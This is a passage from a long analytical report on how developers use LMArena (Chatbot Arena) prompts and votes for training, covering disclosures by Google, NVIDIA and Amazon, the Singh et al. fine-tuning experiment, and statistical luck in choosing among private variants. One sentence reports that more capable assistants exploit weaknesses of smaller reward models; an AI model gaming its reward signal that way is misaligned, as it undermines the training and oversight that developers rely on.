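LMArena accepted the list. It promised in its reply to mark retired models, and committed in its revised policy to recording them publicly from 15 June 2025. Arena now directs readers of its *Leaderboard Changelog* to GitHub for these updates.

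In its policy of 30 April 2026, Arena says that each public model typically has the same chance of appearing, with adjustments that include showing new and leading models more often. Arena also says that it corrects scores for unequal sampling. This protects the ranking, but developers whose models appear more often still receive more prompts.

The same policy requires at least one public model in every battle and reserves at least 20% of battles for public models alone. Private variants can therefore appear in up to 80% of battles and account for up to 40% of all model appearances. Arena still allows developers to test several variants, subject to capacity, and sets no limit per developer. It also has not adopted the separate retirement quotas and may still retire a model because newer or cheaper ones exist.

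In the version online in October 2026, Arena no longer mentions new and leading models as examples. It allows adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience", which could cover the same practice or a different one.

The 2025 estimates are too old to show which developers receive the most data now. They cover a period when Arena had about 3 million votes, and by June 2026 it had more than 82 million. Arena says more than half of the models on its text leaderboard are now open, but that doesn't show how many prompts each model received.

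## What developers have disclosed about training on Arena data

Google and NVIDIA have named Arena data in public accounts of how they trained their models. Amazon considered an Arena dataset for one stage of training but chose another dataset. The makers of the leading closed models, including Google for Gemini, do not list their post-training data in this much detail, so outsiders have to infer what those companies did with the Arena prompts they received.

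A developer that "trained on Arena data" may have kept the visitors' questions and discarded everything else, or it may have used the old answers or the votes as well. Each form of use passes on a different part of the record:

| Form of use | Visitor's words | Old model's answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing new answers to Arena prompts | The question that the new model learns to answer | Discarded | Not needed |
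| Imitating whole conversations | The question and any follow-ups | The text that the new model learns to produce | Sometimes a filter on which conversations to keep |
| Training a reward model | Context for judging the answers | One of two answers to compare | The label |
| Guiding the choice of other data | Examples of what people ask | Usually ignored | Sometimes a sign of which topics need work |

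### New answers to visitors' questions

Google made the clearest disclosure. In *Gemma 2* (2024), the Gemma Team at Google DeepMind reported using "the prompts, but not the answers" from LMSYS-Chat-1M to post-train the Gemma 2 open-weight models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

If the dataset contained the request for a nursing cover letter with a reply from Vicuna, Google would have kept the request but replaced Vicuna's letter with a new one. A larger "teacher" model wrote most of the new answers, and the Gemma models were trained to imitate them.

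Zheng and colleagues had suggested this approach when they released LMSYS-Chat-1M in 2023. They thought the prompts were valuable by themselves, since other models could write new answers. Vicuna was the default model on their site, and its 13-billion-parameter version alone accounted for 490,712 of the million conversations, but Google would have had little reason to train a new model to imitate it by mid-2024.

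The visitor's words and the teacher's answer play different parts in fine-tuning. The chip maker NVIDIA, which also builds open-weight models under the name Nemotron, sets out the usual formula in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). For each token of the answer, training tries to reduce

−log p(y_t | x, y_<t),

where y_t is the token, y_<t is the part of the answer before it, and x is the conversation up to that point. The visitor's request appears only in x. The model learns what to write after such a request, but it does not practise writing requests. The wording of the request still affects the weights, because the probability of every token in the answer depends on it.

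The weight of a single chat depends on how the developer averages these terms. NVIDIA first averaged over all answer tokens, so a 10,000-token answer counted a hundred times as much as a 100-token one. The model became worse at giving short answers to long inputs, so in the second stage NVIDIA gave each conversation equal weight, which increased the influence of short chats.

Google used prompts from the public LMSYS-Chat-1M dataset for supervised fine-tuning and then for reinforcement learning, with a reward model about ten times the size of the model being trained. Google trained the reward model on labelled comparisons in English but did not name their source. The comparisons can't have come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, because it contains no votes.

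Google also removed duplicates from the data, along with examples containing certain personal information, unsafe or toxic model outputs, or "mistaken self-identification". This last problem arises easily when one model learns from another's answers. For example, if a visitor asked which company made the chatbot and the answer named a competitor, Gemma could learn to give the wrong name.

This is good evidence that Google trained on Arena prompts, but it covers only one public dataset from 2023. Google described the additions to its post-training data as a mixture of "internal and external public data" and did not itemise the internal part, so it is unknown whether Google also used prompts that Arena had sent to its models. Google also did not report how many of the million prompts it kept. It presumably dropped the non-English ones, because its post-training data was English-only.

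### NVIDIA's use of Arena prompts

NVIDIA has documented the same method for several models. For Nemotron 3 Nano (2025), it took conversations from LMSYS and from WildChat, another public collection of chatbot logs, and generated new answers with OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. To make the conversations longer, it had the same model write further user messages. NVIDIA reused this chat data for Nemotron 3 Super in 2026, so a question someone typed in the summer of 2023 could help train two NVIDIA models more than two years later.

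The fullest disclosure is the model card for Nemotron 3 Ultra, in which NVIDIA (2026) counts 226 training datasets. Two of them consist of chats that started from Arena prompts. One has 646,738 samples without a reasoning trace, and the other has 644,286 samples in which the model reasons before it answers. NVIDIA names five Arena releases as sources of prompts. Three are preference sets with 55,000, 100,000 and 140,000 entries, and the other two are smaller sets with about 4,000 and 5,000.

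*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA's technical report, describes the procedure. GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, writes several answers to a prompt (four, according to the card), and a reward model picks the best. GLM-5 then plays the user, using strategies such as asking for clarification, challenging an assumption or applying the answer to a new situation. NVIDIA sometimes leaves a weaker answer in an earlier turn so that the new model learns to cope with an imperfect conversation. NVIDIA trains the new model only on the final answer.

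NVIDIA's process seems to keep very little of the original conversation. For example, if a visitor asked for a cover letter and then complained that the first draft invented a qualification, NVIDIA would keep her request, discard the original answers, and use a simulated user to write the follow-ups.

NVIDIA also seems to have got many samples from some prompts. The card lists the set of about 4,000 prompts as the only source for the 646,738 samples without reasoning, or roughly 160 samples per prompt. The card may leave out some sources, though, because the technical report also mentions WildChat. For the samples with reasoning, the five sets contain about 304,000 prompts in total, or one for every two samples.

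### Imitating whole conversations

A developer can also train a new model on an old model's answers instead of writing new ones. The new model then picks up the old model's style, knowledge and mistakes, and it may also learn to refuse the same requests.

Zheng and colleagues tried training on Arena data in the paper that introduced LMSYS-Chat-1M. They trained two models from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model. They trained HighQuality-7B on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. For Upvote-7B, they used user votes to select 39,000 conversations with open models. They compared both with Vicuna-7B, which was trained on ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations shared by users.

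| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, before fine-tuning | None | 42.4 | 3.95 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, Meta's own assistant | Not given | 45.8 | 6.27 |
| Vicuna-7B | 370 million | 49.8 | 6.17 |
| HighQuality-7B | 33 million | 47.7 | 6.03 |
| Upvote-7B | 19 million | 45.0 | 5.86 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to grade answers to open-ended questions out of 10. HighQuality-7B scored close to Vicuna with less than a tenth of the fine-tuning tokens. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the prompts were about as good as ShareGPT's, and that the open models' answers limited Upvote-7B's performance.

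The trial doesn't show whether the votes helped. Upvote-7B was trained on fewer tokens than HighQuality-7B, with different prompts and teachers, and the team didn't train a third model on randomly chosen conversations with open models for comparison. The team also warned that LMSYS-Chat-1M might contain questions from both tests, which could have raised the scores. Both were small research models from 2023, when the best open models were much weaker than the best closed ones.

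In the same paper, Zheng and colleagues also used the logs to train Vicuna-7B to recognise harmful messages. They took the 1,000 messages that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged most strongly in each of five categories, along with 1,000 ordinary messages. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each message, and Vicuna learned to produce these explanations. The researchers added 3,000 ShareGPT conversations for variety.

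On 110 difficult messages, the model's F1 score rose from 0.35 to 0.65, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4. F1 penalises both missed messages and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Arena conversations can therefore help to train models for purposes other than chat.

Clear cases of a large developer training a released model to imitate whole Arena conversations are harder to find. NVIDIA lists LMSYS-Chat-1M among the public datasets for Nemotron 3 Ultra, with a collection date of April 2025. In that entry, NVIDIA doesn't specify which training stage used the dataset or whether the training data included the dataset's original answers. NVIDIA describes using only the prompts elsewhere, so it may have done the same here.

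### Training a judge on the votes

NVIDIA also provides the clearest case of Arena preference data being used to train a reward model. FriendliAI, a company that hosts AI models, reproduces NVIDIA's description of a reward model built on Qwen3. According to FriendliAI's *Dedicated Endpoints*, the training data included Arena's set of 140,000 preferences, safety comparisons, and NVIDIA's own preference dataset, HelpSteer3. FriendliAI's *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* also lists the Arena set for a later version of the model.

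NVIDIA limited the Arena data to "commercial-friendly models only". This probably means that it kept a battle only if both models' terms allowed commercial use of their answers. If so, it probably excluded votes between closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The reward model is "generative", meaning it writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. It reads the conversation and two candidate answers and assesses the strengths and weaknesses of each. It then rates each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 (the first answer is much better) to 6 (the second is much better). An Arena vote could show which half of the ranking scale was right, but NVIDIA would have needed a further rule or label to choose the exact number.

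*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes the reinforcement learning that follows. The assistant writes several answers to each prompt, and the reward model compares every possible pair, so eight answers require 28 comparisons. NVIDIA turns the results into rewards and adds a bonus for good answers that are also short.

The data for this step, which NVIDIA took from Nemotron 3 Nano, included the commercially usable part of the same Arena set. Visitors' questions therefore became practice tasks, and the votes helped train the judge model that scored the answers.

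Nemotron 3 Ultra's chat data is described as "user prompts" with new answers. According to the model card, a reward model from this same series chose among GLM-5's four answers. Arena's preference data therefore influenced which answers Ultra learned to imitate, even though the votes were not part of the chat data.

It is impossible to tell how large this influence was, because NVIDIA mixed the Arena votes with other preferences and did not give their share when describing the reward model. For Ultra's own reinforcement learning from human feedback, NVIDIA trained a larger reward model, because more capable assistants had become better at exploiting the weaknesses of smaller reward models. It reported using more training data for the larger model but did not name the datasets in that account.

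### The dataset that Amazon passed over

In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a similar decision at Amazon with the opposite outcome. They published a complete post-training recipe based on public data, ending with reinforcement learning from human feedback. For that last stage, they considered prompts from an Arena preference dataset, from HelpSteer3, and from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's older dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. They removed pairs with empty or otherwise defective answers, then scored the rest with Skywork, a public reward model.

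| Dataset | Original pairs | Usable pairs | Tokens in preferred answers | Tokens in rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 84,402 | 53,502 | 1,055 | 624 |
| HelpSteer3 | 38,459 | 29,506 | 439 | 373 |
| HH-RLHF | 112,052 | 75,815 | 79 | 73 |

Skywork's scores mostly matched the Arena votes, averaging 17.06 for the answers voters preferred and 12.08 for the others. Even so, Chang and colleagues used the 75,815 HH-RLHF prompts for the final training run.

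Amazon gave reasons for some of its choices. Training on HH-RLHF harmed coding and instruction following until Amazon filtered the dataset. HelpSteer3's prompts were hard for the reward model to score reliably, and training on them made the assistant worse at scientific reasoning. Prompts with complex instructions or tool use were unsuitable for a similar reason. Amazon did not name the Arena set in any of these findings, and it is unclear whether the company ever tested it.

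Amazon wanted only the prompts from these datasets. It discarded the old answers and votes and used Skywork to score the new model's responses. The length of the old answers therefore probably doesn't explain the decision, even though the preferred Arena answers were 69% longer than the rejected ones and this stage was meant to make responses more concise.

Chang and colleagues still used Arena prompts to monitor training. Every five training steps, they checked the model's reward on the second version of ArenaHard, a test made from difficult Arena prompts in which an AI judge compares answers. The model did not train on those prompts.

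### Prompts as a guide to other data

A developer that uses Arena prompts to decide what other data to buy or write could start by sorting the prompts by topic. It might find that code makes up a much larger share of the prompts than of its own data. If it also has the votes, it could look for topics on which its model tends to lose.

Zheng and colleagues did the sorting step in 2023, but only to describe their dataset. They used a language model to turn each prompt from 100,000 English conversations into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings had similar numbers. They then divided the prompts into 20 groups and had GPT-4 summarise 100 typical examples from each. Most of the questions were about coding and software.

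Some groups contained many near-copies of one template, which scripts may have submitted in bulk. A developer that matched its training data to the raw proportions would have prepared its model for those scripts.

A developer can also give a language model a few real prompts and have it write more of the same kind. NVIDIA discloses something close to this for Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose model card lists LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts among the starting material for synthetic instruction-following tasks in reinforcement learning. NVIDIA does not explain there how it turned the prompts into tasks. One plausible method is to keep the visitor's topic and add a requirement that a program can check, such as a cover letter in exactly three paragraphs.

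This form of use is the hardest to detect from outside. If a developer lists only its finished datasets, outsiders cannot see that Arena prompts influenced what data it bought or generated. The new model would be trained on the kinds of tasks that Arena's visitors request, even though its training data would contain no answers or votes from Arena and perhaps no text that visitors wrote.

### How strong the evidence is for each developer

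The evidence ranges from a plain statement of use to mere opportunity. In order of strength:

| Evidence | Cases |
|---|---|
| The developer names the Arena data and explains how it trained on it | Google in *Gemma 2*; NVIDIA in *Nemotron 3 Nano*, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |
| The developer lists the data for training without explaining its exact role | NVIDIA's reward model; LMSYS-Chat-1M among Nemotron 3 Ultra's public datasets |
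| The developer examined the data but chose another set for the final run | Amazon's Rufus-Air |
| The developer kept prompts from its Arena traffic | Cohere |
| The developer received prompts and had the visitors' permission to use them | OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google with Gemini |

The companies in the bottom row include those that received the most data. There are decent reasons to suspect they trained on some of it. Arena's terms allow it, Arena shares data with developers partly to help them improve their models, and Google thought Arena prompts were good enough for Gemma. But these companies also run popular chat services of their own, so they may have little need for Arena's prompts. It seems likely that at least one of them has trained on Arena data it received privately, but this is a guess about company behaviour and can't show what went into any particular model.

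A published list of sources that omits Arena doesn't rule out training on Arena data either. In *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), NVIDIA named ShareGPT and WildChat as the sources of 20,000 chat prompts, and HelpSteer2 as the source of prompts for reinforcement learning from human feedback. But it described some of its other real user prompts only as coming from public datasets with permissive licences, which could have included Arena data.

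Test scores are even less informative about whether a developer trained on Arena data. One *Llama-Nemotron* model's score on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 69.1 to 88.1 while the model trained on the HelpSteer2 prompts. A developer can evidently make a large gain on such a test without using Arena data in that stage of training.

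## Whether access to Arena data improves a model

Training on Arena data could improve a model only on the kinds of questions people ask on Arena, or it could improve the model in general. Training on riddles and letter-counting puzzles might raise a model's leaderboard rank without making it more useful to a law firm that needs long contracts summarised. But if a model learned to write working code from Arena's programming questions, it would be more useful almost anywhere.

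Arena's prompts don't represent how people use AI in general, so a gain on Arena doesn't guarantee a gain in everyday use. Singh and colleagues point out that Arena capped prompts at 12,000 characters, which excludes long documents, and that its users skew towards software developers. The 33,000 conversations that LMSYS released in 2023 include dozens of questions that mention Star Trek but none that mention Chaucer.

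### The fine-tuning experiment

Singh and colleagues tested the effect of Arena data by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter base model that Cohere uses for its Command family on three mixtures of training examples. They drew 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples from Arena battles and the rest from a private collection covering instruction following, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. They kept everything else in the set-up the same.

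Each run used 166,400 examples, in 1,300 steps of 128. If no example appeared twice, the 30% mixture contained about 50,000 Arena examples and the 70% mixture about 116,000.

The team then had each model answer the 500 English prompts in ArenaHard. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was better than the one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's assistant of about the same size. The team also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, to see whether any gain carried over to a different kind of task.

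| Arena share of training data | Arena examples | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | About 50,000 | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | About 116,000 | 49.9% | 65.9% |

With 500 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The jump from 23.5% to 42.7% is far too large to be due to chance. The further rise to 49.9% is less certain, particularly because the team trained only one model on each mixture.

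Most of the gain came from the first 50,000 Arena examples, which added 19.2 percentage points. About 66,000 more added another 7.2 points.

### How 26 percentage points became 112%

In the abstract, Singh and colleagues report a relative gain of up to 112%. This is the rise in the win rate divided by the starting value:

(49.9 − 23.5) / 23.5 = 1.12.

This number depends heavily on the opponent. In the Bradley-Terry model, an improvement multiplies a model's odds of winning by the same factor against every opponent. Here the odds rose from about 0.31 to 1 to almost exactly 1 to 1, a factor of 3.24. Against a weaker opponent that the 0% model beat half the time, the same improvement would have raised the win rate to 76%, a relative gain of 53%. Against a very strong opponent, it might have raised the win rate from 5% to 15%, a relative gain of about 190%.

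The Arena scale doesn't have this problem, because a given improvement is worth the same number of points against any opponent:

400 × log₁₀ 3.24 ≈ 204 points.

That would be a gain of 204 points, about three times the 64-point gap between GPT-4 Turbo and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. About 154 of those points would come from the step from 0% to 30%.

But the conversion only works if Arena's voters would have preferred the new model as often as GPT-4o did, which the team didn't test. The true gain would probably be smaller, because ArenaHard consists of difficult prompts, while Arena also gets greetings and simple questions, on which two competent models do about equally well.

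The team could have tested this directly and fairly easily by entering the 0% and 70% models on Arena as private variants and waiting for votes. By the paper's approximation, a score based on n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n points. With 500 votes for each model, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 43 points, easily small enough to detect a gain of 204. The team did enter other models on Arena for a different part of the study, but limited their number to avoid taking up too much of the voters' time.

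### What the model could have learned from the Arena examples

Singh and colleagues describe the Arena pool only as "samples from Arena battles". They don't say in the preprint's main text or appendices which models wrote the answers or whether they used the votes to choose which answers to keep.

Cohere had complete conversations from at least two sources. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models wrote many of the answers in the first, the public releases. The second was 43,729 battles involving Command and Aya models, which Arena had shared privately. Even with both answers from every battle, the private set would supply only about 87,000 examples, so the 70% mixture needed data from somewhere else unless the team repeated examples.

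What the experiment shows depends on which models wrote the answers. If much stronger models wrote them, the small Cohere model may have improved mainly by imitating those models. A developer might then get a similar gain by having the same strong models answer any large collection of questions. If Cohere's own models wrote the answers, more of the improvement probably came from the prompts.

This also affects how far the result applies to developers that receive Arena data only through traffic, usually without a rival's answers. To get the same gain as in the experiment, they might first have to write better answers, as Google did with public Arena prompts for Gemma 2.

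Format is another possible explanation. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do well on Arena. A model can learn to write this way from a few thousand examples. If GPT-4o also rates such answers higher, the trained model could have won more comparisons without its answers becoming more accurate.

A fourth mixture would have helped to separate these explanations. The team could have replaced the Arena conversations with an equal number from WildChat, the other public collection of chatbot logs, and used the same models to write the answers for both. If the WildChat version had also reached about 50%, the benefit would have come from realistic questions and good answers in general. NVIDIA's large gain on ArenaHard with HelpSteer2 prompts is already some evidence for this.

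The model may also have seen some of the test prompts during training, since ArenaHard's prompts and the training pool both come from Arena. The team calls ArenaHard a held-out set but, in describing the experiment, doesn't mention searching the training examples for the 500 prompts or close copies of them.

### Whether the model became better in general

MMLU accuracy was 66.5% without Arena data, 64.4% with the 30% mixture and 65.9% with the 70% mixture. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific and "do not translate to broader generalization".

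This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. MMLU mostly measures academic knowledge, which a model acquires during its initial training, and a short period of fine-tuning rarely adds much. A model could become much better at finding bugs or writing a nursing cover letter without answering any more MMLU questions correctly. MMLU is a good test of whether Arena data makes models forget things, and the results on that are mildly reassuring. Accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points with the 30% mixture but by only 0.6 with the 70% mixture, so the harm didn't steadily increase with the share of Arena data.

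Zheng and colleagues got a higher MMLU score by fine-tuning Llama 2 on Arena conversations, but this doesn't show that Arena data improves a model more than other instruction data would. They started from a model that had received no fine-tuning, so other instruction data might have worked as well. In the Cohere experiment, even the model trained with 0% Arena data had plenty of other instruction data.

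Better evidence would come from tests closer to real use, such as programming tasks, long documents and blind comparisons by people who don't use Arena. Cohere's private training pool also included mathematics, code and several languages, and the 70% model was trained on less than a third as much of this material as the 0% model. Tests in those areas could have shown whether performance there fell as the ArenaHard score rose.

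Singh and colleagues describe their estimate as conservative. They trained only three models, didn't tune the settings, and think that some proprietary developers may have trained on 5 to 10 times as much Arena data. These are good reasons to think that a developer could get more out of a small model like theirs, but weaker reasons to expect an equally large gain for a leading model. A company with a popular chatbot already has huge numbers of real conversations of its own, and the researchers also found that extra Arena data brought smaller gains.

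### Why last month's prompts could help with next month's

Arena's prompts keep changing, so a developer can't simply memorise the test. But people often repeat some questions, and old prompts show what kinds of questions are likely to come next.

Singh and colleagues measured how often prompts were repeated in Cohere's 197,217 single-turn conversations from Arena, which they had selected from 567,319 records. They counted both exact copies and near-copies. To find near-copies, they converted each prompt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and looked for pairs of lists with a similarity above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum.

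Removing duplicates shrank the data by 20.14% on average and by 26.5% in March 2025. The team left out February because it had too little data.

Some of these duplicates probably came from the way Cohere collected the prompts. When a battle pairs two Cohere models, Cohere receives the same prompt twice. Three of its private variants were running at once on 11 March, so such battles could explain part of the March peak. The team's script also sent Arena the same question about the models' identity roughly 150 times a day, though only a small fraction of those messages would have reached Cohere.

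Month-to-month repetition is more relevant to a developer preparing for future battles, and neither of these problems affects it much. In the Cohere data, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% including near-copies.

A rough calculation shows how much a model could gain from memorising repeated prompts. Suppose the developer has already seen 7.3% of next month's prompts, and its model wins every battle on those prompts but only half of the others. Its overall win rate would rise from 50% to 53.65%, a gain of about 25 points on the Arena scale. With 9%, the gain would be about 31 points. Either could change the order at the top of the leaderboard, where gaps are often small. But even these gains assume a perfect record on repeated prompts, which is very unlikely, so memorisation on this scale can't account for anything close to 204 points.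 Most of a gain that large would have to come from learning the general type of question or the kind of answer that wins.

The 7.3% figure may understate the overlap for a company with more traffic. Cohere only saw prompts that went to its own models, so it would have missed a December prompt that was repeated in January and went to models from Google and OpenAI. A company with several months of prompts would also find more matches than one with a single month. But many exact repeats are probably greetings or famous puzzles, such as the number of r's in "strawberry", which developers already know about and gain little from seeing again.

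Old data also becomes less representative as Arena's users change. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% between April 2023 and December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, but had fallen back to 6.2% by January 2025. A developer that trained a model on the 2023 releases would have used data with a much larger share of English prompts than the model would later receive on Arena.

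The team concludes that a large, recent sample of prompts gives a developer a significant advantage the following month. This is plausible, but the team didn't test it by training a model on one month's prompts and measuring its performance on the next month's. The ArenaHard experiment can't test it either, because its test prompts are fixed.

### From a test score to an unfair advantage

The study's broader argument is that unequal access to data gives some developers an unfair advantage on the leaderboard. For that to be true of this route, four things have to hold:

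1. Training on Arena data raises a model's ArenaHard score.
2. A model that improves on ArenaHard will also improve on Arena.
3. Some developers have much more useful Arena data than others.
4. Those developers train on it, or otherwise use it to shape their models.

The experiment is good evidence that Arena data can raise a small model's ArenaHard score, even though the cause is uncertain.

LMArena's main objection is that the result doesn't support a claim of a 112% gain on Arena itself, because ArenaHard is a static test of 500 prompts with an AI judge and no human labels. The objection is correct. In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, Singh and colleagues report the gain on ArenaHard, which they describe as a test set from the Arena distribution. This careful wording may partly result from discussions with LMArena, which had said it was working with the team to amend disputed claims.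 In the preprint's introduction, however, the team estimates that training on Arena data can significantly improve a model's ranking, which goes beyond what it tested.

The team's best defence is that ArenaHard ranks models almost exactly as Arena's voters do, with a reported correlation of 98.6%. The platform's own researchers also created the test, so LMArena can't easily dismiss a large improvement on it as irrelevant. However, a correlation across many different models may not hold for one model trained on data that closely resembles the test. Some of the gain would probably carry over to Arena, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

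OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic clearly received far more Arena traffic than other developers. But the experiment compared a model trained on some Arena data with one trained on none, so it didn't test the benefit of having more data than other developers. LMArena's public datasets already contained far more than the roughly 116,000 examples in the largest mixture, so a small lab could probably have obtained much of the measured gain from them.

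The companies with the most traffic would gain an advantage only from data missing from the public releases, such as additional or more recent prompts. To measure that advantage, the team would have needed to train one model on the public data and another on both public and private data, then compare them on new battles. The experiment suggests that adding more data brings diminishing returns, so recent prompts may be the more valuable part of private access.

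The final claim is that the developers with the most data actually use it. Singh and colleagues consider this likely, mainly because developers have a strong motive to rank high on Arena. The clearest disclosures of training, from Google and NVIDIA, concern public datasets. Singh and colleagues also note that a developer can gain from the data without training on it directly, so a company that says it doesn't train on Arena conversations could still benefit from them.

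### Overfitting or learning what people want

The model in Singh and colleagues' experiment may have specialised in Arena's kind of prompt, but the experiment doesn't really show overfitting as they define it. In their definition, an overfitted model has learned the quirks of its training data, so it does well on familiar inputs and worse on new ones. If the ArenaHard prompts were absent from the training data, this model improved on questions it hadn't seen before. Its results on MMLU barely changed.

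Specialisation can still be a problem for people who use the leaderboard to choose a model. The team cites Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. If developers put more effort into the kinds of prompts Arena users write and less into long documents, their models would rise on the leaderboard faster than they improved for many customers.

LMArena takes a more favourable view, replying that any substantial rise in a model's Arena score must come from a substantial improvement in the model. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note apparently from the platform, similarly argues that Arena keeps testing models on fresh prompts and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. Both replies were mainly about testing many versions of a model, but the same reasoning applies to training. If a developer uses thousands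 of votes to train a model not to invent qualifications in a cover letter, the model has improved.

Fresh prompts protect Arena against most memorisation, but much less against a model that has learned what voters like. If voters prefer bulleted lists even when these add nothing, a model can win more votes on new questions by using them, without giving better information. LMArena is therefore wrong to say that a higher score has to mean a substantial improvement, unless "improvement" just means that Arena's voters like the model more.

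In *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) distinguishes training on the test set, which is like getting the exam questions in advance, from training on the test task, which is like working through many past papers. A student may learn the subject well from past papers, but the exam is still a poor way to compare students if only some of them have the papers.

On this view, LMArena and its critics could both be right. A developer with a million recent Arena prompts might use them to make a model that people do prefer, and the leaderboard would correctly place it above a rival on Arena's prompts. But a reader might conclude that the developer had better methods, or that its model would be better for unrelated work. Both conclusions could be wrong if the model ranked higher because its developer had more Arena data.

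### The proposal to release all the data

Dominguez-Olmedo proposed in May 2025 that LMArena release all its data, so that every developer could train on it before submitting its next model. He thought the limits proposed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* wouldn't be enough, because companies would keep the data they had already collected, those with more models on Arena would still collect new data faster, and rich companies could buy human preference data elsewhere.

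He expected that, after a full release, any additional data a rich company could buy would be worth less and less. The fine-tuning experiment partly supports this, since most of the gain came from the first 50,000 Arena examples. For the same reason, a full release might bring a modest benefit to a lab that already uses the public datasets. The release would help such a lab most if it included recent prompts, or many more prompts in languages and subjects that the public datasets cover poorly.

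The platform had given overfitting as a reason for publishing only 20% of its data, but it also argues that fresh prompts keep the leaderboard reliable. These claims are hard to reconcile, because publishing old prompts should do little damage if fresh ones are enough to prevent overfitting. If developers can overfit to old prompts, the companies that receive them privately can already do so, and withholding them from everyone else makes the comparison less fair.

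The case for caution is stronger with fixed tests such as ArenaHard. Once its prompts, or close copies of them, are in developers' training data, a high score could reflect memorisation. Arena could hold back a small set of prompts for such tests. This wouldn't help with prompts that developers had already received through live traffic, but it would be a much smaller restriction than withholding most of the data.

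A full release could also make Arena scores less informative about other uses, because every developer would have a reason to train heavily on Arena's kind of prompt. Dominguez-Olmedo accepts this and thinks the added pressure would make people consider how much they should care about the benchmark. A high score would mean that Arena's community likes a model, and readers would have to decide whether that matters for their work. That is reasonable to expect of researchers who follow the debate, but many people who see a leaderboard in the news won't know how developers prepared for it.

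Privacy is a more serious obstacle, and his post doesn't discuss it. Publishing every conversation would expose the identifying details that automatic tools miss to anyone, whereas private sharing exposes them to a limited number of companies. LMArena's July 2025 policy of publishing all the votes but only some of the conversations avoided much of this risk, but votes without their conversations are almost useless for training.

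LMArena could have gone further by publishing a large sample of data every month from users who had explicitly agreed to its publication. Smaller labs would then have had recent prompts to train on, and outside researchers could have tested whether one month's data helps a model in the next month's battles. The large developers would still have received their share of the prompts first.

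## Choosing model versions by Arena score, and what voters reward

Votes can affect which version of a model a developer releases, even if the developer never trains on Arena conversations. The developer can enter several finished versions on Arena as private variants and release the one that voters liked best.

Singh and colleagues say that developers commonly have several candidates that perform about equally well overall, each a little better at different tasks. A clear lead on Arena could easily settle the choice between them. Outsiders can't see what a developer does with the results of a private test, so it is hard to know how often Arena results decide the choice.

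### Luck and real differences

An Arena score comes from a limited number of votes, so it is partly luck. If a developer tests ten equally good variants, a few will score too high by chance, and the developer will probably pick one of those.

Suppose N variants are equally good and their scores have independent, bell-shaped errors with standard error σ. On average, the highest score will exceed the variants' true strength by c_N × σ, where

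c_N = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx.

Here φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from it falls below x. The formula averages over every possible value x of the largest error. Any of the N variants could have that error, and the errors of the other N − 1 must all fall below x.

| Variants tested | c_N | Expected luck if σ = 10 (about 1,200 votes each) | Expected luck after 3,000 votes each |
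|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points | 14 points |

The vote counts are based on a standard error of 347/√n, where n is the number of votes. The gain from adding variants soon shrinks, and going from 10 to 27 adds only about five points.

This kind of luck inflates the score but doesn't affect the public, because any of the variants would have served them equally well. Votes influence the released model only if the variants really differ.

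If the variants' true strengths also vary, with a standard deviation of τ, the best observed score will on average exceed the group's true average by

c_N × √(τ² + σ²).

A fraction τ² / (τ² + σ²) of the winner's lead over the average reflects a real preference among voters, and the rest is luck. With ten variants, τ = 20 and σ = 10, the winner would score 34.4 points above the average. About 27.5 of those points would be real, and 6.9 would be luck.

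New votes shrink the part of a version's advantage that came from luck, but not the real part. If Arena pools n old votes with m new ones, the lucky part shrinks to n / (n + m) of its original size. A lucky 15 points after 1,200 votes would fall to 7.5 after 1,200 more votes, or to 1.5 after 10,800 more.

This distinction explains much of the argument over how large the effect is. Singh and colleagues simulated variants with an average score of 1200 whose true strengths differed. In the body of the paper, they report that testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points, but their summary of the same simulation gives about 100 points for 10 variants. The first figure implies a total spread of about 27 points between variants and the second about 65, so at least one of them is probably a mistake.

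LMArena objected that the team had chosen the spread arbitrarily. This criticism is fair because the spread determines the result. LMArena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, fading to zero as new votes arrive. The 11-point gain is close to the 14 points in the table, but it covers only luck, not what a developer gains by finding a variant that voters really do prefer.

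### The private tests and the Aya-Vision experiment

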